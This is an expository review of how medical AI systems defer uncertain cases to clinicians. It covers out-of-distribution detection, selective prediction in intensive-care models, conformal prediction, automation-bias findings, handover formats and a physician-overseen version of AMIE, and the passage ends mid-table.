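
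Their 14,427 cases, from 17 sites in California and Hawaii, included 199 rare conditions. They used 68 of these for training, 66 for choosing settings and 65 for testing, with no overlap, so the network had never seen the conditions in the test. It has one output for each common condition and one for each of the 68 rare training conditions. The training loss has two parts:

loss = −log p(exact condition) + λ × −log p(correct group),

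where the group is either "common" or "rare", and p(rare) is the sum of the 68 rare outputs. The system abstains when p(rare) is high. If a photograph of an unseen condition gives each rare output a probability of 1%, none of them stands out, but together they reach 68%.

| Method | AUROC for detecting unseen rare conditions |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.681 |
| Highest softmax probability | 0.721 |
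| One shared "rare" output | 0.756 |
| 68 rare outputs, λ = 0 | 0.783 |
| 68 rare outputs, λ = 0.1 | 0.794 |
| Ensemble of five networks, λ = 0.1 | 0.830 |

The weight λ has to stay small. At λ = 1 the AUROC fell to 0.713, and accuracy on the common conditions fell to 50.5%, compared with 75.6% without the group term. Training on a wider variety of rare conditions raised the AUROC from 0.731 with 17 conditions to 0.794 with all 68. The improvement had not levelled off, so a developer with a larger set of rare cases could probably do better.

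The ensemble did best on high-risk conditions, which can cause death or permanent harm, with an AUROC of 0.892 on 64 cases. Its AUROC was 0.943 for patients with dark brown or black skin, but this result covers only 18 rare and 28 common cases.

To choose a threshold, Roy and colleagues assigned a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer and 0.5 to an unnecessary abstention on a common condition. The total penalty was lowest when the system abstained on 92% of the rare cases. But rare conditions made up 44% of the test cases and only about 22% of the full dataset. With fewer rare cases, each abstention is more likely to be unnecessary, so a system used in a clinic should abstain less often than this result suggests.

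This approach needs labelled examples of rare diseases. The results show that a network can learn to recognise some conditions it has never seen, but the test cases came from the same collection as the training cases, so we don't know if it would still do so with a new clinic's photographs.

### Detecting new scanners and missing new tumours

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 detectors that can be added to a finished network. Its 14 medical datasets cover microscope images of tumours, video of gallbladder surgery, and brain scans. The tumour images are the most informative because some differ from the training images only in the scanner and others only in the type of tumour. The table shows the AUROC for telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones, with a range where there were two sets of images.

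| Detector | New scanner | New tumour type, same scanner | New tumour type, species and scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, all layers | 0.986–0.998 | 0.715–0.738 | 0.990 |
| Distance, one late layer | 0.569–0.603 | 0.525–0.637 | 0.626 |
| Highest softmax probability | 0.517–0.550 | 0.537–0.602 | 0.541 |
| Energy | 0.527–0.562 | 0.550–0.609 | 0.550 |

The best detector combines Mahalanobis distances from all the network's layers. It identified images from a new scanner almost perfectly but was far less reliable with a new type of tumour. Gutbrod and colleagues explain that the early layers respond to edges and colours, which change with the scanner. These results are probably optimistic, because the researchers tuned the detectors on other images from the same unfamiliar datasets, and a hospital has no such images for a change it does not expect.

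Detectors based on the network's outputs did little better than guessing, and sometimes did worse. A network trained to identify surgical instruments averaged 79% confidence when it called a familiar image a "grasper", whether or not it was right. Its "grasper" answers averaged 94% confidence on video of robotic instruments in pig kidney operations, which it had never seen.

The ranking of detectors doesn't transfer well between tasks either. *OpenMIBOOD* found that the best methods for everyday photographs were often poor choices for medical images. Distance-based methods did best in its tests, but on Google's skin photographs Mahalanobis distance did worse than softmax confidence. Roy and colleagues think this happened because they had too few cases of some conditions to estimate the spread of 512 features, which requires more than 260,000 numbers.

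#### Unfamiliar does not always mean wrong

A detector estimates whether an image is unusual, but a hospital needs to know whether the model is wrong about it. A new camera can cause anything from no harm to complete failure. A detector could raise the same alarm for Google's breast-screening system, which needed only new thresholds for newer scans in London, and for the glaucoma models, which became useless with a new camera.

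Lundström and Lindvall (2022), in *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers' Quality Assurance Approaches for AI*, point out that a change in the images may not affect the model, but that checking its outputs instead misses any change that makes it less accurate without altering its overall pattern of answers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* adds that developers design networks to give the same output despite small changes in an image. Outputs therefore carry less information about a new camera when the network handles that camera well.

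A detector can miss even an obvious mark. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested 40 detectors, including on photographs of skin marked with ink. The network had learned to classify lesions from photographs without ink. With Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which is similar in colour to the lesions, than for black ink. Most of the other detectors also did worse on marks whose colour differed from the lesions. The researchers recoloured the colour charts that appear in some photographs, which helped rule out other differences between the images as the cause.

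One suggested explanation is that colour already varies a lot between ordinary training images, so the Mahalanobis method gives little weight to differences in colour. Removing the colour-sensitive directions from the features reduced the problem for several detectors, but a developer would first have to know that colour was the cause.

No study described here directly measures how often detectors flag harmless changes and miss harmful ones. The tumour results come closest, but the main ones give the network's accuracy only on familiar images, so they don't show how much each change reduced accuracy. The skin results show missed errors more clearly, because labelling a rare condition as a common one is always wrong.

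### How many alarms are right when unfamiliar cases are rare

In the first section's invented example, 10% of patients were unfamiliar, and most of the scope check's alarms were correct. Unfamiliar patients are usually rarer. Suppose a clinic takes 10,000 photographs, 100 of them unfamiliar, and sets its detector to flag 5% of the familiar ones. The detector will raise 495 false alarms, even if it catches all 100 unfamiliar photographs.

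How many unfamiliar photographs a warning sign catches depends on its AUROC and on how its scores are distributed. The table assumes that scores for familiar and unfamiliar images follow normal curves of equal width. This assumption fits Google's skin classifier well. For an AUROC of 0.83, it implies that a threshold that classifies 95% of one group correctly will misclassify 61.6% of the other, and Roy and colleagues report 61.4%.

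| Detector's AUROC | Similar to | Unfamiliar caught, of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | New scanner, best detector | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 0.83 | Unseen skin conditions | 38 | 495 | 7% |
| 0.72 | New tumour type, best detector | 21 | 495 | 4% |

Whether these alarms are worth acting on depends on how bad a deferral is compared with an error. As in the first section, suppose the model is wrong about 3% of familiar patients and 30% of unfamiliar ones, and that 20 deferrals are as bad as one error. Deferring the flagged patients is then worthwhile only if the model would get more than 5% of them wrong. It would get 7.3% of flagged patients wrong with the best detector, 4.9% with the middle one and 4.1% with the weakest, so only the best detector's alarms are worth acting on at this setting.

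A stricter threshold makes each alarm more likely to be right but catches fewer unfamiliar photographs. If the middle detector flagged only 1% of familiar photographs, 14% of its alarms would be right, but it would catch only 16 of the 100 unfamiliar ones. To catch 80, it would also have to flag about 3,000 familiar photographs.

These figures apply when unfamiliar cases arrive one at a time. If a clinic replaces its camera, every photograph changes at once, and a good detector would flag nearly all of them. The clinic would notice the jump in alarms within a day, but it would already know about the camera change.

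### What a patient's record already shows

Hospital records can reveal some changes more reliably than image analysis can. Anthony and colleagues note that the information recorded with an image can identify a new device or site but not an ink mark. The table compares recorded facts with detector results.

| Change | Recorded fact that reveals it | AUROC of the best detector above |
|---|---|---|
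| Scanner or camera missing from training data | Device model in the image file | 0.986–0.998 |
| New type of tumour | Organ or suspected tumour on the request form | 0.715–0.738 |
| Child, for software validated on adults | Date of birth | – |
| Rare skin condition | None before diagnosis | 0.830 |
| Ink on the skin | None | Depends on the colour |

A simple rule based on the camera model would have flagged every Chákṣu photograph and none from approved cameras. In the tumour example, the detectors performed poorly on a change that a pathologist would often know about from the request form. The reason for an examination, or indication, can also show that a patient is outside the validated population, as persistent vision loss does for IDx-DR.

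When a clinic knows that a camera is new, it can check whether the change is harmless by testing the model on photographs with known diagnoses. A small test is enough to reveal a severe failure. The deep ensemble found one of 24 glaucoma cases in the Chákṣu photographs, which puts its true sensitivity with that camera below about 21% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Showing that a model is safe takes more cases, because a small test can miss a moderate loss of accuracy.

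Such rules need an accurate list of the patients and devices in the training data. The list can be hard to compile because, as *CURE-OOD* (2026) notes, researchers often collect medical images over many years, and survival studies can need a decade of follow-up. Records can also miss changes, such as Lundström and Lindvall's example of a software update that alters a CT scanner's images. A rule based only on the scanner's model name would not catch that update.

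Before someone diagnoses a rare skin condition, the patient's records contain no warning of it, so a detector that analyses the photograph may be the only automatic warning. At the 5% setting above, a detector as good as Google's would miss 62 of every 100 patients with such a condition.

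## Intensive-care models that defer the wrong cases

Deferral can also fail on rare conditions when the model has seen them in training and the patients come from the hospital that supplied its data. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) tested models that predict which of 25 conditions a patient has during a stay in intensive care, in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*. For 15 of the 25 conditions, the main model ranked patients by risk less accurately after it deferred its most uncertain answers than it had when ranking everyone, although deferral should have left a more reliable set.

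That model, MedFuse, combines two networks. One processes the series of measurements in a patient's record and the other a chest X-ray. MedFuse then gives a separate probability p for each condition. The measure of uncertainty is entropy,

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is highest when p is 50% and falls to zero as p approaches 0% or 100%. The researchers deferred more and more patients in order of entropy, calculated the AUROC of the accepted patients at each step, and summarised the results over all coverage levels as the selective AUROC.

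MedFuse had an AUROC of 0.739 on all patients and a selective AUROC of 0.705. Models that used only the record or only the X-ray also did worse after deferral, as did two other models that combined both. According to the paper's introduction, combining data sources degrades deferral, but the results don't support this, because MedFuse's selective AUROC was higher than that of either single-source model (0.625 and 0.643).

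A condition's prevalence explains the pattern better. The averages below are calculated from the published results for each condition. The last column is for a version of MedFuse, discussed below, that was trained with extra weight on rare conditions.

| Conditions | AUROC, all patients | Selective AUROC | Selective AUROC, extra weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine found in more than 23% of patients | 0.744 | 0.789 | 0.759 |
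| Sixteen found in fewer than 23% | 0.736 | 0.657 | 0.767 |
| All 25 | 0.739 | 0.705 | 0.764 |

Deferral helped with all nine common conditions and hurt with 15 of the 16 rarer ones. The exception was conduction disorders (faults in the heart's electrical system). The X-ray alone was a good guide to these, perhaps because it shows pacemakers.

### How deferral can leave a worse set behind

An invented example shows why rarity matters. A model assesses 1,000 patients for a condition that 74 of them have.

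| Model's probability | Patients | Patients with the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 40 |
| 10% | 200 | 20 |
| 2% | 700 | 14 |

The model is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC is 0.82. Because every probability is below 50%, the most uncertain patients are also at the highest risk. Deferring the first group removes the patients the model identified best, and the AUROC falls to 0.69. Deferring the second group too leaves 700 patients with identical scores, including the 14 sick patients the model failed to identify, and the AUROC falls to 0.50.

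Whether this is harmful depends on what the hospital does with the deferred patients. If clinicians assess all 300 of them, they see 60 of the 74 sick patients. If the model answers "no" for everyone it accepts, deferral also lowers the error rate among accepted patients from 7.4% to 2.0%. With the losses used in the first section (20 for a missed disease, 0.5 for a deferral), the model should answer "no" only when the risk is below 2.5%, so it should defer exactly these 300 patients. A low selective AUROC therefore shows that the hospital can't rely on the model to find the condition among the patients it accepts, but it is weak evidence that the model deferred the wrong people.

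The real results for acute cerebrovascular disease, which includes stroke, are similar. About 8% of patients had it. MedFuse ranked the full set of patients well, with an AUROC of 0.856, but its selective AUROC was 0.560.

### Calibration one class at a time

Lechuga López and colleagues attribute the failures to miscalibration that the usual average hides. That average is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, a researcher sorts the model's answers into groups with similar confidence and compares each group's accuracy with its average confidence:

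ECE = sum over groups of (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|,

where n_m is the number of answers in group m and n is the total. The class-by-class version applies the same formula separately to patients with the condition and patients without it.

In another invented example, 50 of 1,000 patients have a rare condition. The model answers "yes" with 90% confidence for 20 patients and is right about 10. It answers "no" with 96% confidence for the other 980 and is right about 940, or 95.9%. The overall calibration error is only about 0.9 percentage points (0.02 × 40 + 0.98 × 0.1), even though a "yes" is right only half the time. The model answers "no" with 96% confidence for 40 of the 50 patients who have the condition, so the calibration error among those 50 is 79 points.

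MedFuse showed the same contrast. Its error, averaged over the 25 conditions, was 2.1 points overall, but 49.2 points for patients with the condition and 8.9 points for patients without it. In MedFuse and the two other combined models, conditions with a larger error among the patients who had them tended to have a lower selective AUROC.

These class-by-class figures need care. The paper's formal definition groups patients by the model's answer, but the formula it uses for the estimates groups them by their true diagnosis, which gives even a perfectly calibrated model an error. Gastrointestinal bleeding affected 7.1% of the training patients. A model that gave everyone a 7.1% risk would be calibrated but useless, and its error would be 92.9 points for patients with bleeding and 7.1 for the others. MedFuse's errors were 89.6 and 7.2. For this condition, the large error mostly reflects how rarely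 the model recognises bleeding, which recalibration can't fix. Rarity could also explain the link between this error and selective AUROC, since it raises the error and lowers selective AUROC.

### Three attempted repairs

| Version of MedFuse | AUROC | Selective AUROC | Overall calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.739 | 0.705 | 2.1 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.739 | 0.705 | 2.0 |
| Extra weight on rare positives | 0.742 | 0.764 | 4.9 |
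| Group-aware priors | 0.743 | 0.729 | 8.3 |

Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant, could not have improved the selective AUROC, because it doesn't change how the model ranks patients or the order in which it defers them.

Giving rare positives more weight in training worked better. Calibration error among patients with the condition fell from 49.2 to 8.4 points, but overall calibration error more than doubled. Selective AUROC rose for all 16 of the rarer conditions and fell for eight of the nine common ones. For acute cerebrovascular disease, it rose from 0.560 to 0.872, although ordinary AUROC barely changed. But Lechuga López and colleagues describe the gains across the three combined models as small on average and rarely statistically significant.

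The first invented example suggests how this works. Suppose the 74 sick patients count 12.5 times as much in training, so that the sick and the healthy have about equal total weight. An ideal model's odds then rise 12.5-fold, which moves its probabilities from 40%, 10% and 2% to 89%, 58% and 20%. The middle group is now the most uncertain. Deferring it raises the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.83, because the accepted patients come from both ends of the ranking. But the model reports 89% for a group in which only 40% are sick, and acting on those answers would produce 60 false alarms out of 100. A hospital could avoid this by keeping the calibrated probabilities and setting separate cut-offs for "yes" and "no", based on how harmful each error is.

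Group-aware priors, a training method meant to make models robust to changes in the mix of patient groups, gave a smaller gain and the worst overall calibration.

### Retinal photographs from another country

All the intensive-care patients came from the same data source. To test deferral on a different population, Srivastava, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect diabetic retinopathy in American retinal photographs and tested them on Indian ones, in *Rescuing referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images*. When a standard network deferred the most uncertain half of the Indian photographs, its AUROC on the rest was 0.91. When it deferred 70%, the AUROC fell to 0.82. On new American photographs, deferral improved the results.

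The cause was a group of healthy Indian eyes that the network confidently classified as diseased. It was more confident in some of these wrong answers than in any of its correct "healthy" answers. Deferring more cases therefore removed correct "healthy" answers while keeping the false alarms. Monte Carlo dropout, one of the uncertainty methods in the previous section, did not prevent this.

One of the two remedies that worked, split referral, ranks the "diseased" and "healthy" answers separately by confidence and defers the same share of each. This keeps deferrals from falling mostly on the less confident kind of answer, and it requires no retraining. Srivastava and colleagues prove that with split referral, accuracy on the remaining cases rises as more cases are deferred, provided that more confident answers are more often right within each kind.

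The other remedy, domain-adversarial training, uses unlabelled photographs from the new population. While the main network learns to diagnose the American photographs, a second network learns to predict which country each photograph came from, using the main network's internal features. Training penalises the main network when the second one succeeds, which pushes it to rely on signs of disease that look the same in both countries. The table shows the AUROC averaged over deferral rates for the photographs and for a similar test on chest X-rays.

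| Method | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.868 | 0.836 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.870 | 0.827 |
| Importance weighting | 0.851 | 0.822 |
| Split referral | 0.964 | 0.880 |
| Domain-adversarial training | 0.979 | 0.882 |

Importance weighting, which gives American photographs that resemble Indian ones more influence in training, did not help. Srivastava and colleagues note that it is hard to make it work in large networks.

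Split referral is easier for a clinic to adopt than adversarial training, which requires local images first. But split referral would not help the 1,000 patients in the first example, because the model's answer for all of them is "no".

### Higher accuracy and many missed abnormalities

*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* (Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. The researchers trained five networks to detect abnormalities such as polyps and inflammation in images from inside the digestive tract. They used 837 training images of one resolution and 5,909 test images of other resolutions, as a stand-in for new equipment. The AUROC was 0.723, compared with 0.994 when they split the images at random. The small number of training images may explain some of this fall.

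Deferring the images with the highest entropy raised accuracy from 68.3% on all images to 85.2% on the most confident quarter. Specificity among these 1,477 images was 98.5%, but sensitivity was only 61.1%. By these figures, about 525 of the accepted images were abnormal, and the networks missed about 204 of them while raising about 14 false alarms.

Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues conclude that deferral reliably picks out confident normal cases, but in their results about 18% of the accepted "normal" answers were wrong. The error rate without deferral was about 32%, but 18% is still far too high for a clinic to leave those images unread. Accuracy improved mainly because the networks rarely raised false alarms about normal images.

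The researchers also recalibrated the networks using labelled images from the new resolutions. Temperature scaling with a constant of about 3 cut the calibration error from 17.2 to 3.6 points and left the AUROC at 0.723. An answer that had 95% confidence before would now have about 73%, so a fixed threshold of 95% would defer many more images. The networks would still defer images in the same order, so a polyp they missed with high confidence would be among the last to reach a doctor.

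*Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) proposes a system that reports a patient's risk and abstains only when that estimate seems unreliable. If a patient has a 30% risk of lung cancer, "no cancer" is probably right, but the 30% is more useful to a doctor. A second network learns to recognise unreliable estimates from artificially altered images. In tests that included kinds of alteration the network had not trained on, this reduced calibration error among accepted cases by 18 to 25% compared with deferring on confidence. The method offers no guarantee for a change unlike any of the alterations.

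### Sets of diagnoses with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee without assuming that the model's probabilities are right. It returns a set of possible diagnoses, built from labelled patients whom the model did not see in training. With 99 such calibration patients and a target of 95%, a simple version works as follows:

1. For each calibration patient, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. A high score means that the truth surprised the model.
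2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 95th smallest as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.88.
3. For a new patient, include every diagnosis whose score is at most 0.88, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 12%.

If the model gives three diagnoses probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, the set contains the first two. The guarantee assumes that the new patient is exchangeable with the calibration patients, meaning that every ordering of the 100 patients is equally likely. The new patient's score then has the same chance of taking any of the 100 ranks, so it falls within the first 95 with a probability of at least 95%.

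*Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* explains that a conformal prediction set for a yes-or-no question can contain one answer, both or neither. *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* treats a set containing both subtypes of lung cancer as an abstention.

The 95% is an average, like overall calibration. If 5% of patients have a rare condition, prediction sets that never include it can still meet the 95% target. According to *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026), most medical applications do not address such failures in difficult subgroups. One remedy is to calculate a separate cut-off for each diagnosis. *Enhancing Patient Selection in Sepsis Clinical Trials Design* does this for three sepsis outcomes: rapid death, persistent illness and recovery.

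### StratCP: acting on some patients and deferring the rest

The average can also hide errors among the patients a hospital acts on. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* describes StratCP, a method by Jin, Moon and Zitnik that adds separate guarantees for the patients it selects for action and those it defers. It works with an existing model without retraining it.

For the first group, the hospital sets a limit on the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected patients for whom the model is wrong. Suppose a model identifies brain tumours with a mutation in the IDH gene, which affects diagnosis. The hospital has 999 calibration patients and 100 new ones, and sets a limit of 5%. At one cut-off score, the model selects 40 of the new patients. Among the calibration patients, 19 without the mutation scored at or above that cut-off. StratCP adds one to be cautious, which makes 20 in 1,000, or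 2%. About 2 of the 100 new patients should therefore be false discoveries, and 2 out of the 40 selected is 5%. StratCP selects the largest group that stays within the limit.

The remaining patients are harder to diagnose than average, so a cut-off calculated on everyone would be too lenient for them. StratCP therefore applies its selection rule to the calibration patients too, and uses only those it would have deferred to build the sets of diagnoses. It can also use clinical guidelines to favour sets whose diagnoses make sense together, such as neighbouring grades of retinopathy.

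The researchers tested StratCP with two large pretrained models, one for retinal photographs and one for microscope images of tissue. They compared it with ordinary conformal prediction, which acts whenever its prediction set contains a single diagnosis. Across 39 eye conditions, StratCP selected an average of 119.2 patients with 4.8% false discoveries, while the ordinary method selected 97.5 with 4.0%. For IDH mutations, StratCP's false discovery rate was 4.6%, while the ordinary method's was 9.6%, which exceeded the limit. StratCP also selected brain-tumour patients likely to survive at least 18 months, and 95.4% of these selections were correct, compared with 77.7% when relying on the model's top prediction.

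Jin, Moon and Zitnik's poster *From predictions to error-controlled decisions* estimates that diagnosing one type of brain tumour from ordinary stained slides would save 8.7 laboratory days and $1,650 per case by avoiding molecular tests. The researchers have not yet run prospective trials. The 5% limit also covers only wrong decisions to act, so it does not measure how many mutations the model misses.

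### What happens when patients are no longer exchangeable

Both of StratCP's guarantees assume that new patients are exchangeable with the calibration patients. A new scanner or an unfamiliar group of patients can break this assumption. If patients without the mutation scored above the cut-off three times as often at another hospital, about 6 of the 40 selections (15%) would be wrong, but the stated limit on the false discovery rate would still be 5%. StratCP therefore needs labelled calibration data from the place where doctors will use it.

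Weighting can restore the guarantee for some covariate shifts, where only the mix of patients changes. If people over 75 make up 10% of the calibration patients and 50% of the new ones, each older calibration patient should count 5 times and each younger one about 0.56 times. This works only if the weights are right and the calibration data include enough patients of each kind. If all the calibration patients are adults, no weighting can restore the guarantee for infants. Weighting by age also can't correct for a scanner that changes the images.

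Local recalibration covers more kinds of change because it replaces the old calibration patients with labelled patients from the new population. However, a 95% target requires at least 19 of these patients, since with fewer the method has to include every diagnosis. A separate guarantee for acute cerebrovascular disease would need 19 patients who have it, which would mean labelling roughly 240 intensive-care patients in all.

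Even then, the guarantee is an average over many possible groups of calibration patients. With 19 patients, about one hospital in seven would get a cut-off whose true coverage is below 90%, and would keep it until it recalibrated. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) argues that a common defence of small calibration sets in effect assumes frequent recalibration on fresh patients, and that this is infeasible in clinical practice. With 99 patients, true coverage would usually lie between about 90% and 99%.

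Recalibration restores the error rate but doesn't make the model better at telling patients apart. If the model has become much worse, StratCP can stay within its error limit only by selecting fewer patients and returning longer lists of diagnoses for the others. For the glaucoma models that failed on a new camera, it would probably send almost every photograph to a clinician.

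## What clinicians do when a model hands them the case

Deferral helps only if the clinician who receives the case judges it well. The joint results in earlier sections come mostly from old readings, and they assume that clinicians decide a deferred case as they would if the hospital had no AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians. The assumption did not fully hold, because clinicians who knew a model had deferred to them left more conditions untreated.

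### "The model defers to you"

The researchers wrote 45 cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, a sudden and dangerous difficulty in breathing. Pneumonia, heart failure and COPD (chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting narrowing of the airways) commonly cause it, and a patient can have any combination of the three or none. Doctors treat pneumonia with antibiotics, heart failure with drugs that remove excess fluid, and COPD with steroids, so each case required three decisions. An AI model gave each condition a score from 0 to 100.

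Each clinician worked through nine cases in an online survey:

1. The first three cases came without AI, to measure how well the clinician did alone.
2. The researchers then introduced the model and divided the clinicians at random. One group of 125 would see every score. The other 134 would see the message "the model defers to you" in place of misleading scores. Before continuing, they had to confirm that a deferral says nothing about whether the patient has the condition.
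3. Six more cases followed, and three of them included at least one misleading score.

The deferral was close to ideal because the researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold. They withheld 28 of the model's 135 scores, and only about 11% of those were correct. A hospital can't do this because it doesn't know the diagnoses in advance. The study shows how clinicians respond when a system defers almost exactly the right cases. The table gives their treatment decisions on the conditions with misleading scores.

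| | No AI | Misleading scores shown | Misleading scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False negative rate (needed treatment not given) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| False positive rate (unneeded treatment given) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

The drop in accuracy from 62% to 50% measures automation bias. Clinicians who saw a wrong score missed more necessary treatments and gave more unnecessary ones. Withholding the scores brought unnecessary treatment back to its usual level but did not reduce missed treatment. The difference in accuracy between 62% and 55% could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatment from 31% to 42% was statistically significant.

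Missed treatment may be the more harmful error in these patients. With the losses used in the first section (20 for a missed disease, 1 for a false alarm), withholding the scores would not have reduced the total loss on these conditions. If 50 of 100 decisions concern a condition that needs treatment, the total loss is 330 without AI, 438 with the misleading scores shown and 441 with them withheld.

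Deferral looks better across all 135 scores, because clinicians in the deferral group still saw 107 of them, most of which were right. Clinicians' accuracy on those 107 was 76% without AI, 81% in the group that saw every score and 83% in the deferral group. Weighting the shown and deferred sets by size gives overall accuracy of roughly 73% without AI, 75% with every score shown and 77% with deferral. A simulation that assumed clinicians would perform as usual on the deferred conditions would have predicted 79% with deferral.

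### Why a deferral might lead to undertreatment

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations. Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the model had found nothing, even though they had just confirmed that it didn't mean this. They may also have given too much weight to the conditions whose scores they could see. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia may think mainly about heart failure. This would be availability bias, the tendency to judge something more likely because it comes to mind easily. It could explain why deferral reduced the harm from wrong predictions in an earlier study by Bondi and colleagues, on a wildlife conservation task, where participants saw either all of the AI's output or none.

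The effect differed by experience with decision support software. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used it in practice, the false negative rate rose from 30% without AI to 43% after a deferral. Among the 78 who had, it rose only from 35% to 37%. If experience explains the difference, training could solve much of the problem. But the researchers did not test the difference for significance, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be physicians rather than physician assistants or nurse practitioners.

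The main result also calls for caution. The preregistered outcome was diagnostic accuracy, which deferral almost restored to its usual level (63% without AI, 53% with misleading scores shown, 62% with them withheld). The rise in missed diagnoses, from 39% to 46%, was not statistically significant. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may have affected the later ones. Clinicians also spent about two minutes on each written case and could not examine the patient, order another test or come back an hour later. In a hospital, some of the missed treatments would probably have started later that day.

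Even so, the result matters for learned deferral, which compares the model's chance of being right with the clinician's. Suppose the model's best answer has a 58% chance of being right. A system that learned from clinicians' ordinary accuracy of 62% would defer. But if clinicians are right only 55% of the time once they see the message, the model should answer. Developers should therefore measure how accurate clinicians are when they know a model has deferred the case.

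### What clinicians tell each other at a handover

The deferral message in the survey included neither a reason nor guidance on what the clinician should do. Clinicians give each other more information than that when they hand over a patient, and two widely used formats set out what a handover should contain.

SBAR stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. A nurse phoning a doctor might say that a patient has become short of breath (situation), that he had a hip operation two days ago (background), that she suspects a blood clot in the lung (assessment), and that the doctor should come now (recommendation). According to *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), SBAR has become the dominant format for handoffs between clinicians, and there is evidence that routine use makes patients safer.

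I-PASS is a handoff method for changes of shift. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* lists its five parts: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situational awareness (what might go wrong, and what to do then) and synthesis by receiver. In the last part, the clinician taking over repeats the main points, which shows whether they have understood and confirms that they have accepted the patient.

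*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) covers nine hospitals that introduced the I-PASS handover format for their resident doctors. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100, according to The Hospitalist's *Does the implementation of a handoff program lead to improved patient safety?* Handovers did not take significantly longer. The study compared the hospitals before and after the change, so something else may have contributed. The hospitals also trained the residents and had senior doctors observe their handovers, so the format alone may not explain the improvement.

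### Five things an AI handover should state

These formats, together with the survey, suggest what a model's handover should include.

The reason for deferring should come first in the handoff, because it determines what the clinician should do next. If a photograph is blurred, the clinician should take another. If the patient is outside the validated population, the clinician should set the model's answer aside. If two diagnoses are almost equally likely, a test that distinguishes between them would help.

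The findings that the system hands over should be ones the clinician can check, such as the position of a shadow or a blood pressure reading. They should not include the score that the system has just flagged as unreliable, since clinicians who saw misleading scores did worse than those who saw none. If a hospital wants to record the score, it can show the score after the clinician has written down an opinion.

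The handover should also name every condition that the model did not assess. In the survey, clinicians undertreated the conditions on which the model deferred. "Pneumonia remains possible and nobody has assessed it" is clearer than "the model defers to you", although the researchers did not test other wordings.

The handoff needs a separate line for urgency, because a deferred case otherwise joins the end of a queue. A model that can't interpret an image may also be unable to judge how urgent the case is. The hospital then needs a default deadline for review, based on where the patient is and how ill they look to staff.

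Finally, the handover should identify who is now responsible for the case, because software can send a message to a shared inbox that nobody is watching. A named clinician should accept the case, and if nobody does so within a set time, it should go to someone else. The table applies all this to the four-month-old girl in Yongin whose normal thymus a program marked as disease.

| Item | Closest part of SBAR or I-PASS | Example |
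|---|---|---|
| Reason for deferring | Situation | The patient is four months old, and the software is for patients aged 19 and over |
| Findings | Background, patient summary | A shadow behind the breastbone, where infants have a thymus |
| Not assessed | Situational awareness | Pneumonia and every other condition remain possible |
| Urgency | Illness severity | Unknown to the software; read within an hour if the child looks unwell, otherwise today |
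| Owner | Synthesis by receiver | The paediatric radiologist on duty, once she has accepted the case |

Most of these entries need no AI at all, and the hospital could set the deadline and the owner in advance.

### AMIE with guardrails: the physician decides every case

A system can also defer every decision, whatever its confidence. Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is built on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, and interviews patients by text. Vedadi and colleagues designed a version with guardrails, which may not tell a patient what is wrong or what to do about it. It works as follows:

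1. The software asks about symptoms and medical history, forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks further questions to narrow it down. It then summarises the conversation so that the patient can correct it.
2. A separate component checks every reply before the patient sees it. If the reply contains individual medical advice, the component rewrites it, with at most three attempts.
3. After the conversation, the software writes a SOAP note, a standard medical record with four parts: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and examination), assessment (possible diagnoses) and plan. It also drafts a message to the patient.
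4. A physician reads the note next to the full transcript and can edit everything except the transcript. The physician then either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

An unfamiliar patient therefore reaches a physician even when the model is confident, which no confidence threshold can ensure. But the physician reads the model's diagnosis before forming an opinion, which is when automation bias arises.

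Vedadi and colleagues tested the system on 60 invented cases played by actors. Two comparison groups, one of primary care physicians with little experience and one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, interviewed the same actors under the same restrictions. More experienced physicians then reviewed all the notes without knowing who had written them.

| | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Less experienced physicians |
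|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews with no individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Most likely diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Rate of invented or misremembered details | 12.5% | 14.3% | 21% |
| Message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
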